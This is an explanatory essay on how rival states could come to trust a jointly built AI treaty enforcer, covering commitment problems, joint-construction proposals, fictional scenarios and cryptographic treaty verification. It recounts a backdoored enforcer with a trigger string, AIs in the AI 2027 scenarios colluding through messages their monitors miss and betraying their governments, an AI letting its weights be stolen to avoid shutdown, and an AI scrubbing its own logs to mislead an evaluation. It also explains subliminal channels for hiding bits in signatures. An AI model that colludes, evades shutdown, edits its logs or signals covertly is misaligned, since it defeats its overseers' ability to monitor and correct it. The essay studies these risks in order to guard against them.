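# How rival parties could come to trust an AI enforcer they build together

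## What a shared AI enforcer must be trusted to do

A joint enforcer is an AI system that rival parties, such as states or competing firms, build or commission to hold all of them to an agreement. It watches every party, decides whether any of them has broken the rules, and acts if so. No such system exists yet. One obstacle is that the parties who most need a joint enforcer also have the best reasons to corrupt it, and each knows this about the others.

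Suppose two states, A and B, agree to cap the training of AI models. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does with its inputs. Training a strong model takes a very large amount of computation, so A and B write the cap as a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations that no training run may exceed. They move their AI chips into registered data centres. Cameras film the chips, meters record power and network traffic, and inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs to check whether the results match. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) assemble a regime much like this from earlier proposals, with the complete shutdown of a facility as the last resort. A and B add a single AI system that runs in both countries, receives all the measurements and is allowed to cut the power.

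Governments have agreed on much less. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI after a Washington summit in September 2026. Two months later, in Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Neither side has explained how the pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

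### Why a promise is not enough

Political scientists call it a commitment problem when two sides both prefer a deal to conflict but neither can credibly promise to keep it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise to keep the peace. Repeated dealings do not solve the problem, because tit-for-tat repays a betrayal only in the next round, and the man who trusted wrongly may be dead by then.

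A different version, in which one state's power is about to grow, fits an AI race better. In a numerical example of Fearon's model, A and B divide a prize worth 1 each year and value each year at nine-tenths of the one before, so the prize is worth 10 over all years. Today each has an even chance of winning a war that would permanently decide who gets the prize. From next year A's chance will be 90 per cent. Fighting would reduce B's total by 0.5. If B fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus that 0.5, or 4.5. If B waits, the most A can do for it is to hand over the entire prize this year. From next year A will take 0.95 and leave B 0.05, just enough to keep B from fighting at bad odds. B's discounted total would then be only 1.45, so it attacks now. An even split every year would have given each side 5, more than either can expect from the war. A would gladly accept that split today,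 but it has no way to commit itself to keeping the split once its power has grown.

In general, B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of victory before and after its rise, c is B's cost of war and δ is the weight both sides put on next year relative to this one. This can happen without either side being misinformed or especially greedy. B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears an attack.

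Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind pre-emptive strikes and disputes over strategic territory. In both cases, a large and rapid shift of power can break a bargain that everyone preferred to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to a race for superintelligent AI and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. The paper deduces this risk from a model, and Fearon was cautious about how much history the model explains. He thought fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914 but probably did not cause the war on its own.

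Fearon noticed that the rising state could solve this problem by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. A training cap is one way to do that. But A must keep to the cap month after month, in data centres that B cannot see into, so B still has to rely on A's promise.

An enforcer changes A's incentives next year. If it cuts the power within an hour of a run exceeding the cap, A gains little by starting one, and B, knowing this, has less reason to strike now. An enforcer might also help with the other cause of war in Fearon's account, which is that states have reasons to keep secrets or lie about them. Japan in 1904 could not have shown Russia how it planned to win without spoiling the plan. A system that both sides trusted could examine such plans and report only an agreed answer, as information barriers do in warhead inspection.

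### Detecting, judging and acting

The enforcer in the example does three jobs. Detecting means finding out what happened, such as how much power a data centre drew and for how many days. Judging means deciding whether this broke the agreement, which involves weighing doubtful evidence and excuses, and applying rules that nobody wrote with this case in mind. Acting means imposing a consequence.

In arms control, the equipment that rivals share has only ever been used for detection, and people have done the rest. The treaty banning nuclear tests covers these jobs in separate articles, as summarised by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. One article covers the monitoring stations, the data centre and on-site inspections, another covers the measures against a violator, and another covers the settlement of disputes.

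Detection alone is enough to put the parties in conflict. The party on whose territory or property a device works (the host) worries that the device will leak its secrets, and the party that relies on the device's reports (the monitor) worries that the host has rigged it. Under a joint enforcer, A and B are each both host and monitor, so each has both worries.

An enforcer is also limited to what its sensors can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. They also cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It could attribute the other 4.5 million only to China in general or to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. A finding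 of "no breach" would therefore cover only the chips the enforcer knew about.

States have judged breaches by vote. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, and the Board makes the formal finding (*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*). On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against, and Iran's mission called the resolution political, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. That complaint was about the judges, so better instruments would not have answered it. Under the agency's Statute, the Board can itself suspend or end the agency's assistance to a state that fails to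 correct a breach. But sanctions that bind every UN member need a Security Council decision, which Russia and China can veto.

A state considering cheating can therefore hope that its friends will protect it even after inspectors catch it, and its rival has to take that into account. This is the case for giving a machine the other two jobs. The case against is that the vote gives governments their say, and most will be slow to give it up. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) takes the traditional approach and leaves verification to people, for instance a technical body with staff from some of the signatory countries. At the other extreme, the scenario *AI 2027* describes a treaty-keeping AI that American and Chinese AI systems design together.

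An arbitrator may just verify the parties' commitments, or it may also punish those who break them. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* draws this distinction for bargains among AI systems, but it also applies to states. Leskelä expects parties to accept a verifier more easily, even if they have unusual views about what the rules of society should be, because they need only believe that they will benefit from being able to make credible commitments.

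How much trust each job requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do. People can query a false report, and they can overturn a false verdict if no one has acted on it yet, but a false shutdown has done its damage by the time anyone can review it. The actions an enforcer might take range from withholding a licence that a chip needs to run, to cutting a building's power, to armed force. The Shenzhen pledge, if it holds, already rules out an enforcer that launches strikes on its own, since Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

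### Neutral, uncompromised and correctly specified

Before A or B lets such a system into its data centres, each must believe that the system is neutral, uncompromised and correctly specified. The system is neutral if it treats like cases alike, whichever party they concern. It is uncompromised if nobody has altered it or planted anything in it, during its construction or since. The specification is the written statement of what the enforcer must do, must not do and may decide for itself. The system is correctly specified if that statement captures what the parties agreed and meant, and the system follows it. An enforcer can fail any one of these conditions and still meet the other two.

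The enforcer must be neutral, and it can fail to be even if nobody tampers with it and its specification matches what both sides want. Suppose the builders train it mostly on records from A's data centres, because A kept better records. The enforcer then learns A's ordinary habits but not B's. It might raise a false alarm over one in a thousand of A's lawful jobs and one in fifty of B's. B would spend a good deal of its time explaining itself, and some of its lawful work would stop.

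Suppose now that the records are balanced, but a third country's intelligence service reaches the software before installation and plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Whenever a job's label contains a certain string of characters, the enforcer records the job as harmless. The service has told neither A nor B and is keeping the trigger for a crisis. This enforcer favours neither party and its written rules are right, but it is useless against anyone who learns the string. If A had planted the backdoor for its own use, the enforcer would also have been biased, which is perhaps why the belief that an enforcer is neutral is easy to confuse with the belief that it has no backdoor. A could say that it had planted nothing, but Fearon's model shows why a statement that a party loses nothing by making carries no information, because a party with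 something to hide would say the same.

An enforcer can fail because its rules are wrong, even if nobody acts in bad faith and it favours neither side. Suppose A and B set their cap at the amount of computation that a dangerous model requires in the year they sign. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this amount may fall. If a run at half the cap later produces the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent, the enforcer, following the treaty's text, will let both sides continue. Definitions can also become outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten confine their analysis to specialised AI chips and leave open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used for a violation. An enforcer whose rules covered only specialised chips would ignore a warehouse full of this other hardware.

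Leskelä argues that if several parties of similar capability build an arbitrator together, they can be fairly confident that no single party can secretly bias it. Similar capability matters because a builder who understands training much better than its partner may be able to hide things where the partner would not think to look. Even between equals, the argument covers only sabotage by one of the builders, not lopsided records that nobody noticed or a cap that both sides set in good faith at the wrong level.

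### The regress

Suppose A wants to check that the enforcer running in B's data centre is the one they both approved. A standard tool for this is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and a sound hash function makes it infeasible to construct a different file with the same hash. A asks for the hash of the weights in B's machine, compares it with the hash of the approved copy, and finds that they match.

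But a device in B's building calculated that hash, and B could have rigged it to print the right answer whatever it was reading. So A sends its own device. B fears that this device will carry secrets home and insists on taking it apart first, but A fears that B might tamper with it during the inspection. A can have the device add a digital signature to its answers, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A would then notice if anyone altered an answer on its way home. That helps only if the key has stayed secret, which depends on the chip that stores it and on whoever made the chip.

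Even a genuine match proves only that B is running the approved weights. If those weights contained a backdoor when they were approved, B's copy contains it too. To rule out a backdoor, A needs to test how the model behaves, and those tests depend on the people who write the test software and read the results.

The regress arises because every check requires a tool or a person, which the party relying on the check must either trust or check with another tool or person. More checks only lengthen the chain, so in practice each party stops at something it trusts, usually something of its own, such as a computer it built at home or an engineer who has worked for it for twenty years. Its rival has no reason to trust the same thing. A and B therefore need either two separate chains of checks, each ending in something that one of them trusts, or a link that both can accept.

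## Proposals for an AI built by both sides

If A and B build the enforcer together, each can watch what goes into it instead of taking the other's word for it. The idea began with a question about AIs rather than states. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners must then keep paying to ensure that managers work in their interest. Dai thought two AIs could merge with less effort by creating a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. Each would have to check the new AI only once, during its construction.

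Dai expected checking an AI that both sides build together to be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI runs. An existing machine can display one program to an inspector while running another, and the other side did not see its earlier history. Assembling the machine together removes that problem for the machine as a whole, but its parts still have a history that one side did not see.

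### Secure joint construction

Tim Freeman proposed a way for one AI, X, to prove to another, Y, which program it runs. X agrees to let a new machine replace it. X and Y monitor the manufacturing together, so both can see that the new machine runs the program X has declared. X then gives the new machine all its resources and shuts down, leaving Y to deal with a machine whose program it knows. In 2009 Dai pointed out that Y could also hand over its resources and shut down, which would leave a single machine running a program that both had chosen. He called the technique secure joint construction.

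One of the two has to hand over its resources first, and the other might then keep its own. X and Y can remove this risk by programming the new machine to carry out the joint plan only when it has received both sides' resources. If only one side hands over its resources, the machine does exactly what that side would have done, so neither party can lose by going first.

A simple game shows what such a machine can achieve. Suppose that states A and B each get 3 if both keep to their training cap and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that state gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without an enforcer, each state does better by breaking the cap whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Now suppose each state gives a joint machine a plan for both states and a fallback for itself. The machine carries out the plans if they match and the fallbacks if they differ. If both states submit the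 plan "both keep the cap" and the fallback "break it", neither has a reason to submit a different plan, because doing so would get it at most 1 instead of 3.

In general, the parties can sustain any plan that gives each of them at least its security level, which is the most a party can guarantee itself whatever the other does (1 in this game). Unfair plans can pass this test too. Suppose the machine tosses a coin each month. On heads both states keep the cap, and on tails A alone may break it. A then gets 4 on average and B gets 1.5, which is still more than B would get by refusing. A joint machine therefore replaces the court, but A and B still have to negotiate which bargain it will enforce.

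If the jointly built AI maximises the average of both sides' goals, one side may have reason to reject it. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined one AI that succeeds only if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another that needs 60 per cent to become staples. A merged AI that maximised the average would pursue whichever goal had even slightly better odds and abandon the other. The AI with the poorer odds would foresee this and refuse to merge. It would agree only if the merged AI chose between the goals by something close to a coin toss, which an AI that maximises the average has no reason to do.

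Differences in belief also cause trouble. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a safe whose contents each values at 3. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 to them if spent elsewhere. Each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 from trying either, and leave the safe shut, so both AIs would rather stay separate. For A and B, the example counts against an enforcer that serves a blend of two national interests and in favour of one that keeps to terms they have negotiated.

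Two governments still differ from X and Y in two ways. First, X and Y are supposed to be able to read a program and know what it will do, but nobody can predict what a modern model will do by reading its weights. Building the model jointly, like checking that hashes match, establishes only which weights are in the machine. Second, unlike X and Y, governments do not shut down after the handover, so they keep their armies, their spies, and perhaps some undeclared chips.

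Dai noticed a related difficulty. Minds that cannot merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a common goal, with a trusted third party verifying the change. This could continue until only two groups were left, and then, he asked, "who will act as the trusted third party?"

### An institution that keeps its instructions

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that an AI-run institution could pursue its purpose for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a given person. One of their examples, enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, is close to what a joint enforcer would do. They claim that such an institution is feasible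 but do not estimate how likely it is.

The methods for keeping the institution faithful to its instructions matter more here than its long lifespan. Digital error correction can preserve the original system without loss, and copies in many places protect it against accidents. But a working AI has to learn about the world, and what it learns may shift its goals. For a hard case, the institution can start a fresh copy of the original and tell it only what it needs to judge the case. It can also brief several copies differently and have them argue, or have many copies with slightly different backgrounds vote. It can reset routine workers often and have other AIs supervise those that need a long memory.

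Voting reduces only the errors that the copies make independently. If each of three copies has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three inherited the same fault, and so misjudge the same cases, the majority will be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and adding more copies will not help. Every copy would inherit a backdoor in the same way, and resetting the enforcer to its original state would restore it. These methods therefore protect A and B against later drift but not against sabotage before the original was finished.

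Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to align AGI, meaning how to reliably give it the intended goals, but they suspect that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution. They add that a very cautious institution could keep its AIs away from any question that might unsettle their values or, in the extreme, halt technological progress. That would hardly suit A and B, whose cap may need revising within a few years.

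### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario written by forecasters, is the most detailed account of a jointly designed enforcer. It follows an AI race between an American company and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to two endings. The race continues in one ending, while in the other, written to show a more hopeful outcome, the American company slows down and retrains its AI. Both endings include a treaty under which the United States and China replace their AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1.

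In the slowdown ending, the two countries negotiate the deal in 2028. Each country's AI proposes technologies for enforcing a treaty, and each government asks its own AI whether the proposals would work. Diplomats hold the official talks, but the two AIs do most of the negotiating in text messages. The countries agree to refit their chip factories to make tamper-evident chips, which run only AI that complies with the treaty. The two AIs then design that AI, Consensus-1, and give it the primary drive of enforcing the treaty. Both countries gradually replace their old chips with the new ones and finish at the same time, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway and neither can leave once the old chips are gone.

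The AIs have also made their own bargain. The American system is loyal to its oversight committee, but China's, DeepCent-2, is not loyal to the Chinese government. It helps write a treaty that looks good for China but betrays its leaders, in return for property rights to a few distant galaxies. The two AIs arrange this through allusions that the people monitoring their messages miss. DeepCent-2 then advises China's leaders that the treaty favours them, and they sign.

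In the race ending, neither AI is loyal to its makers. After pretending to be hostile to each other, the AIs steer their governments towards a peace deal centred on a shared successor, Consensus-1. Experts on both sides believe it will care about both countries' interests, but the AIs give it a mixture of their own goals and none of the values in the official specifications. Consensus-1 later wipes out almost all of humanity.

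The slowdown version of Consensus-1 is not neutral, since it works against one party. The race version favours neither country, so it would pass a test that looked only for bias towards A or B. No outsider has tampered with it either. Leskelä's argument that equally capable builders can keep one another honest assumes that the builders want different things, so it fails if the two AIs can offer each other more than their governments can offer them. The same conspiracy then controls both AIs, which gives the two governments' checks a common cause of failure, meaning one fault or culprit that can defeat both at once, even though each government thinks its own AI is an independent check on the other's.

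Appendix P argues that people from both sides can train an AI enforcer together. AI companies already train models to follow a written specification, and a treaty is also a written document, so developers who can align an AI to a specification can align one to a treaty. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that alignment is already solved. Early in the same scenario, the American company cannot tell whether its model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things that evaluators can check. If A and B could not tell this about an AI trained on one company's rules, they could not tell it about an AI trained on a treaty either.

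*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes a merger much like the one Dai described. An American AI called Agent-4 expects its makers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. DeepCent's AI starts a few copies of Agent-4 and talks to them without its monitors seeing. Without their human employers' knowledge, the two AIs combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into a joint entity, where they depend on each other so much that neither can defect.

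The US president later orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other for hidden goals. The government gives isolated copies of the two models access to the full memories and logs, and in a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but unfavourable enough to Agent-4 that the president shuts it down.

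Fiction cannot show how likely any of this is, but it suggests that if A and B set their AIs to examine each other or to design an enforcer, they would need records that no AI under examination could have edited. They would also need people, or much simpler tools, able to decide which of two persuasive machines was right.

### Ways the bargain could fail

States have built enforcers over themselves before. The American states gave a federal government control of armed force, and members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty for common rules, but rival great powers have never done so. If AI could reliably keep to a fixed set of rules, it would remove one of their main reasons for refusing, but a deal could still fail in several other ways.

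The AIs might not have permission to bargain. This is a weak obstacle, since leaders can negotiate in person or use different AIs, unless a country has already irrevocably committed to making no deals. A direct conflict of goals does not rule out an agreement either. Suppose party A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war against party B that would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.48 of the prize to A and 0.32 to B, while a lottery for the whole prize at the same odds is worth 0.6 and 0.4, so both prefer the lottery. This does not hold for a party that values the other's losses for their own sake, because it does not count the destruction as a drawback.

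The lack of reliable information is more serious. A saboteur could subtly corrupt a jointly trained successor, and any tool the parties used to look for the sabotage would itself need checking, as would whatever they used to check it. Very capable AIs could use methods that human negotiators have never had: training the successor together, examining each other's weights, and keeping the finished weights in joint custody so that neither side could run or alter them alone. The parties might also accept some remaining doubt if the alternative were worse. But the more of this work the AIs do, the more it matters whether they are honest, which is what A and B are trying to establish.

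Leaders would also have to trust their AIs' advice. They may do so readily, since by then AIs might be running much of the economy and the armed forces, and the same systems would explain why a deal was better than the alternative. China's leaders in *AI 2027* rely on DeepCent-2 in this way. But years of good work are weak grounds for trust, because they show only that an AI is competent and perhaps that it has had no good opportunity to betray anyone.

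Rapid AI progress could both hinder and encourage an agreement. In Fearon's model, a larger and faster shift of power makes an early attack more tempting, and building and verifying an enforcer might take longer than the weaker side can safely wait. But higher stakes also give A and B more reason to negotiate while they still can. If negotiation fails, one side may gain a decisive lead, or the other may attack to prevent it.

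Even a deal that works perfectly could turn out badly for most people. A permanent settlement would fix the balance of power at the time of signing. If the AIs were loyal to particular leaders rather than to their countries, a few people could divide the world among themselves, and the enforcer would protect the division. Small agreements might lead to this faster than anyone intended, because each one that worked would make the next easier to accept.

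### A shared laboratory and a late handover

People could also build the AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, doubt that the two countries would ever accept AI disarmament, because a state that gives up advanced AI also gives up its medical, scientific and economic benefits. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading state could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its model. However, it could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

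One proposal would merge a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one and make the result the best in the world. Both governments would direct their AI investments into the merged lab. Its researchers would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because even the best model is of little use to a state without the chips to run it.

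The joint lab would not enforce anything, since nobody in the plan judges or punishes breaches. But it would give each side's engineers years of experience inside the same training process, which A and B would need to design an enforcer themselves instead of leaving the design to AIs. Goldstein and Salib even regard leaks between the two groups as an advantage. The plan's weak point is that the lab must stay ahead. If the United States secretly ran a better programme, China would be in the same position as before, and to rule that out it would have to know where America's chips were and what they were being used for. An equal split of computing power requires the same knowledge. The lab would reduce what the two countries gain by racing, but it depends on a system for detecting cheating that Goldstein and Salib do not describe.

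Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Plan A starts with detection. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Existing companies keep training AIs under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human minds and spend about ten years using AIs of that level to solve alignment and other problems.

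During that time, safety depends on confining the AIs rather than trusting them. The data centres' outgoing connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and refer anything suspicious to human monitors. Around 2040, if everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, the final say over things like nuclear weapons. People keep the policy layer, so a president would still make everyday decisions, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup.

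Plan A's timetable reflects both the risk that governments give final authority to AIs that nobody has properly verified and the risk that they wait so long that the agreement collapses, as arms control agreements often do. Alexander's example is New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which the two countries stopped carrying out fully in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The planners expect a determined cheat to hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips, and they calculate that those chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

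That 1.5 per cent figure is optimistic. The Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite traced only 78 per cent of the leading chips to named owners. Epoch lacked the customer records and inspection rights that Plan A assumes, so the two figures do not contradict each other, but the plan needs both governments to trace most of the remaining 22 per cent. At the end of the plan, the AIs also return to bargaining privately. Alexander expects that countries or companies will probably give their AIs different values, and that the AIs will settle their conflicts with each other through economic bargaining that people cannot follow. The plan assumes the AIs will be aligned by then. If they are not, people will again be unable to follow the negotiations that matter most.

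### Who designs, who checks and what changes hands

| Proposal | Who designs the AI | Who checks it | What the parties hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure joint construction | Two AIs, by agreement | The same two AIs, during construction | All their resources, after which both shut down |
| AI-run institution | The powers that set it up | Fresh copies of the original and supervising AIs | Enough force for it to resist any challenger |
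| Consensus-1 | The American and Chinese AIs | The same two AIs, as advisers to their governments | All their AI chips, in stages |
| Joint lab | American and Chinese researchers | The researchers, by working side by side | Talent, know-how and public investment |
| Plan A | Companies at first, later AIs working on alignment | Auditors from both countries, human monitors and AIs from rival companies | Access to data centres at first, final say over weapons around 2040 |

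Secure joint construction and Consensus-1 both rely on the enforcer's designers to check it. This is safe for X and Y, who are making their own deal and would cheat only themselves, but dangerous for A and B, because the AIs acting on their behalf may have different goals. Plan A separates designing from checking better than the other proposals do, by delaying the enforcer. For more than a decade, the two countries would instead depend on inspectors and instruments that each had placed on the other's territory.

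## Seismic stations on a rival's soil

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so a state can bury seismometers in a rival's territory to check whether the rival is keeping a ban on nuclear tests. Long before anyone proposed an AI enforcer, Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades working out how both sides could trust the data from such a station. Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician, described the results in a series of papers.

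Suppose A buries a seismometer in B's ground, which makes A the monitor and B the host. The readings travel to A over lines that B controls, so A fears that B will replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day. B fears that the seismometer will report more than tremors, such as radio signals from a nearby base. A therefore wants data that B cannot alter, while B wants to read the data before it leaves the country. Simmons called a method that meets both demands "message authentication without secrecy".

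### From encryption to signatures

Having the seismometer encrypt its readings with a secret key that only A and the device hold would not by itself stop B from tampering with them. Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, imagines a trader who sends a broker the word "buy" or "sell". The two have secretly tossed a coin to decide whether the trader will say the opposite of what he means. An eavesdropper cannot tell what the trader wants, but can always make the broker do the reverse by swapping one word for the other.

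Each message therefore has to contain something that A expects. In an example from *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), the sender adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits together. If B changes any of the encrypted bits, the message decrypts to nonsense, which will end in 16 zeros only about once in 65,536 tries. This largely protects A against forgery, but B is worse off because it sees only scrambled data leaving its territory. If B had the key, it could read the data, but it could also encrypt a forgery. As a compromise, A could use a new key for each message and give B that key once the message has arrived. B would then discover a leak only after it had happened, which Simmons thought might be an unacceptable risk for a long message.

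A shared-key authentication code leaves the reading in plain view. The device adds a short tag calculated from the reading and the secret key. Simmons gives a tiny code of this kind for the trader, and it also works for a seismometer that reports only "quiet" or "blast". Before installing the device, A tosses two coins in secret. One decides whether a genuine "quiet" carries the tag Hi or Lo, and the other decides the same for "blast". If B intercepts "blast, Hi" and wants to send "quiet" instead, it has to guess the tag for "quiet", so A will catch the forgery half the time. Each extra bit in the tag halves B's chances, and a 20-bit tag reduces them to about one in a million.

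B can now read every measurement, but it cannot check the tag without the key, and the tag might itself be a message. Because A holds the key, it can also fabricate a record of an explosion and give it a valid tag. If A then accuses B before the United Nations, B can reply that A made the record up, and no outsider can tell which of them is lying.

Digital signatures remove most of these difficulties. The seismometer keeps the signing key, and everyone else gets the checking key. B can check each message before forwarding it, so neither side has to trust the other even briefly. Omura described this version of Simmons's station in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (1990). A tamper-proof module signs each block of seismic data, and the station sends it to the United States, the Soviet Union, and perhaps a United Nations site. *Authentication of data for monitoring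 a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended the same approach for agreements among many countries, such as a worldwide test ban.

An outsider might still suspect that A, having built the module, kept a copy of the signing key. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, solved this by chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. In the simplest version, A and B each supply a signing module, and a record counts only if it carries both signatures. Neither can then forge a record alone. They could forge one together, but a record of a false explosion would harm B and a record that hid a real one would harm A, so an outsider has good reason to believe a record that both have signed.

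This partly answers the regress of checks. Each party stops checking at its own module, so A and B do not have to find one module that both trust.

### Hidden bits in a valid signature

B can now read every message and check every signature, but A's module might still be sending secrets. Simmons discovered how this could happen while studying a plan to count missiles. He recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) that in 1978 the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. The United States was the host here.

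Klaus Schmeh retells the story on ScienceBlogs (2018). The Americans would shuttle 100 missiles and some dummy loads among 1,000 silos. A sealed unit in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, and a cryptographic module of Soviet design would authenticate the answer. More than 100 positive answers would reveal a breach. The experts had already approved the plan when it reached Simmons, who realised that the Soviet module could hide information about a missile's location in its answers. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 silos, so the Soviet Union could have drawn up a list of 100 targets, and the other 900 silos would no longer have concealed where the missiles were.

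Schmeh could not figure out how Simmons's original attack worked, and he suspects that Simmons confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile. The National Security Agency, which had helped design the system, accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. According to Simmons, the government dropped the plan because of its cost.

A covert channel hides information inside data that looks innocent. Simmons called his version a subliminal channel. In the simplest case, the module secretly has two signing keys, and the host's checking key accepts signatures made with either. The module uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The monitor computes both possible signatures and checks which one arrived. The host sees only a valid signature on a harmless message.

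Some ordinary signature schemes offer this choice without a second key. In the cryptographer Taher ElGamal's scheme, the signer picks a new random number, r, for every signature, and each r produces a different valid signature on the same message. Suppose, for example, that the public numbers are the prime 11 and the base 2, and the secret key is 3. The public key is then 2³, or 8. To sign the message 5, the module calculates x, the remainder when 2ʳ is divided by 11, and then finds a y for which 3x + ry leaves a remainder of 5 on division by 10. Anyone can check the signature (x, y) by calculating 8ˣ · xʸ and dividing by 11. The signature is valid if the remainder is 10, the same as for 2⁵.

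| r | Signature (x, y) | Remainder in the check | Hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 9) | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | (8, 7) | 10 | 01 |
| 7 | (7, 2) | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | (6, 3) | 10 | 11 |

All four signatures are valid, so B accepts any of them, and A's module can send two hidden bits by choosing among them. B could work out r here by listing the possibilities, because the numbers are small, but with a prime hundreds of digits long it can neither recover r nor tell whether the module chose it at random. If A built the module, it knows the secret key and can usually calculate r from the key and the signature. Simmons found that the hidden message could be as long as the visible one, so a prime of 1,000 bits leaves room for about 1,000 hidden bits in each signature. Chaining does not close this channel, because B's signature does not change A's.

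A joint enforcer that signed its reports from inside B's data centre would create the same danger. If each signature could hide 256 bits and the enforcer signed once a second, the hidden channel would carry about a gigabyte a year. Leaking a terabyte of model weights would take about a thousand years, but a password or a summary of B's training methods would get out almost at once.

### Giving the host a share of the randomness

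Simmons had explained the subliminal channel with a story about two prisoners who exchange notes through a warden. The warden reads every note but cannot see the message the prisoners hide in the authentication. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed that the warden also interfere with the notes, and suggested that under a treaty the host country could act as this warden.

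In his signature scheme, A's module first generates a random number and sends it to B in encrypted form, so that it cannot change the number later. B then sends back another random number, and the module must use the product of the two when it signs. Afterwards the module reveals its number, and B checks that it used the product. The module cannot choose the product to encode a hidden message, because it had to commit to its own number before it received B's.

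Desmedt considered this scheme less practical than another, in which A questions the module about each message and B passes the questions and answers along. B multiplies each answer by a random factor, which removes any hidden bits but still lets A verify the answer. A's questions could carry hidden orders to the module, so B scrambles those too. This protects B's secrets without letting B forge data. However, the exchange convinces A only while it takes place. A cannot show it to an arbiter later, so the countries lose the proof for outsiders that made signatures attractive.

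If each message had exactly one valid signature, the module could not hide bits in its choice of signature. But it could still hide them elsewhere. It could send some messages a few milliseconds late, and Desmedt notes that Simmons had already suggested a go-between to stop such timing tricks. The last digits of a seismic reading are mostly noise, so a dishonest sensor could replace them with an encrypted message that looks just as random. B can read those digits but cannot tell from them whether they are genuine.

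### Who signs for the test-ban network

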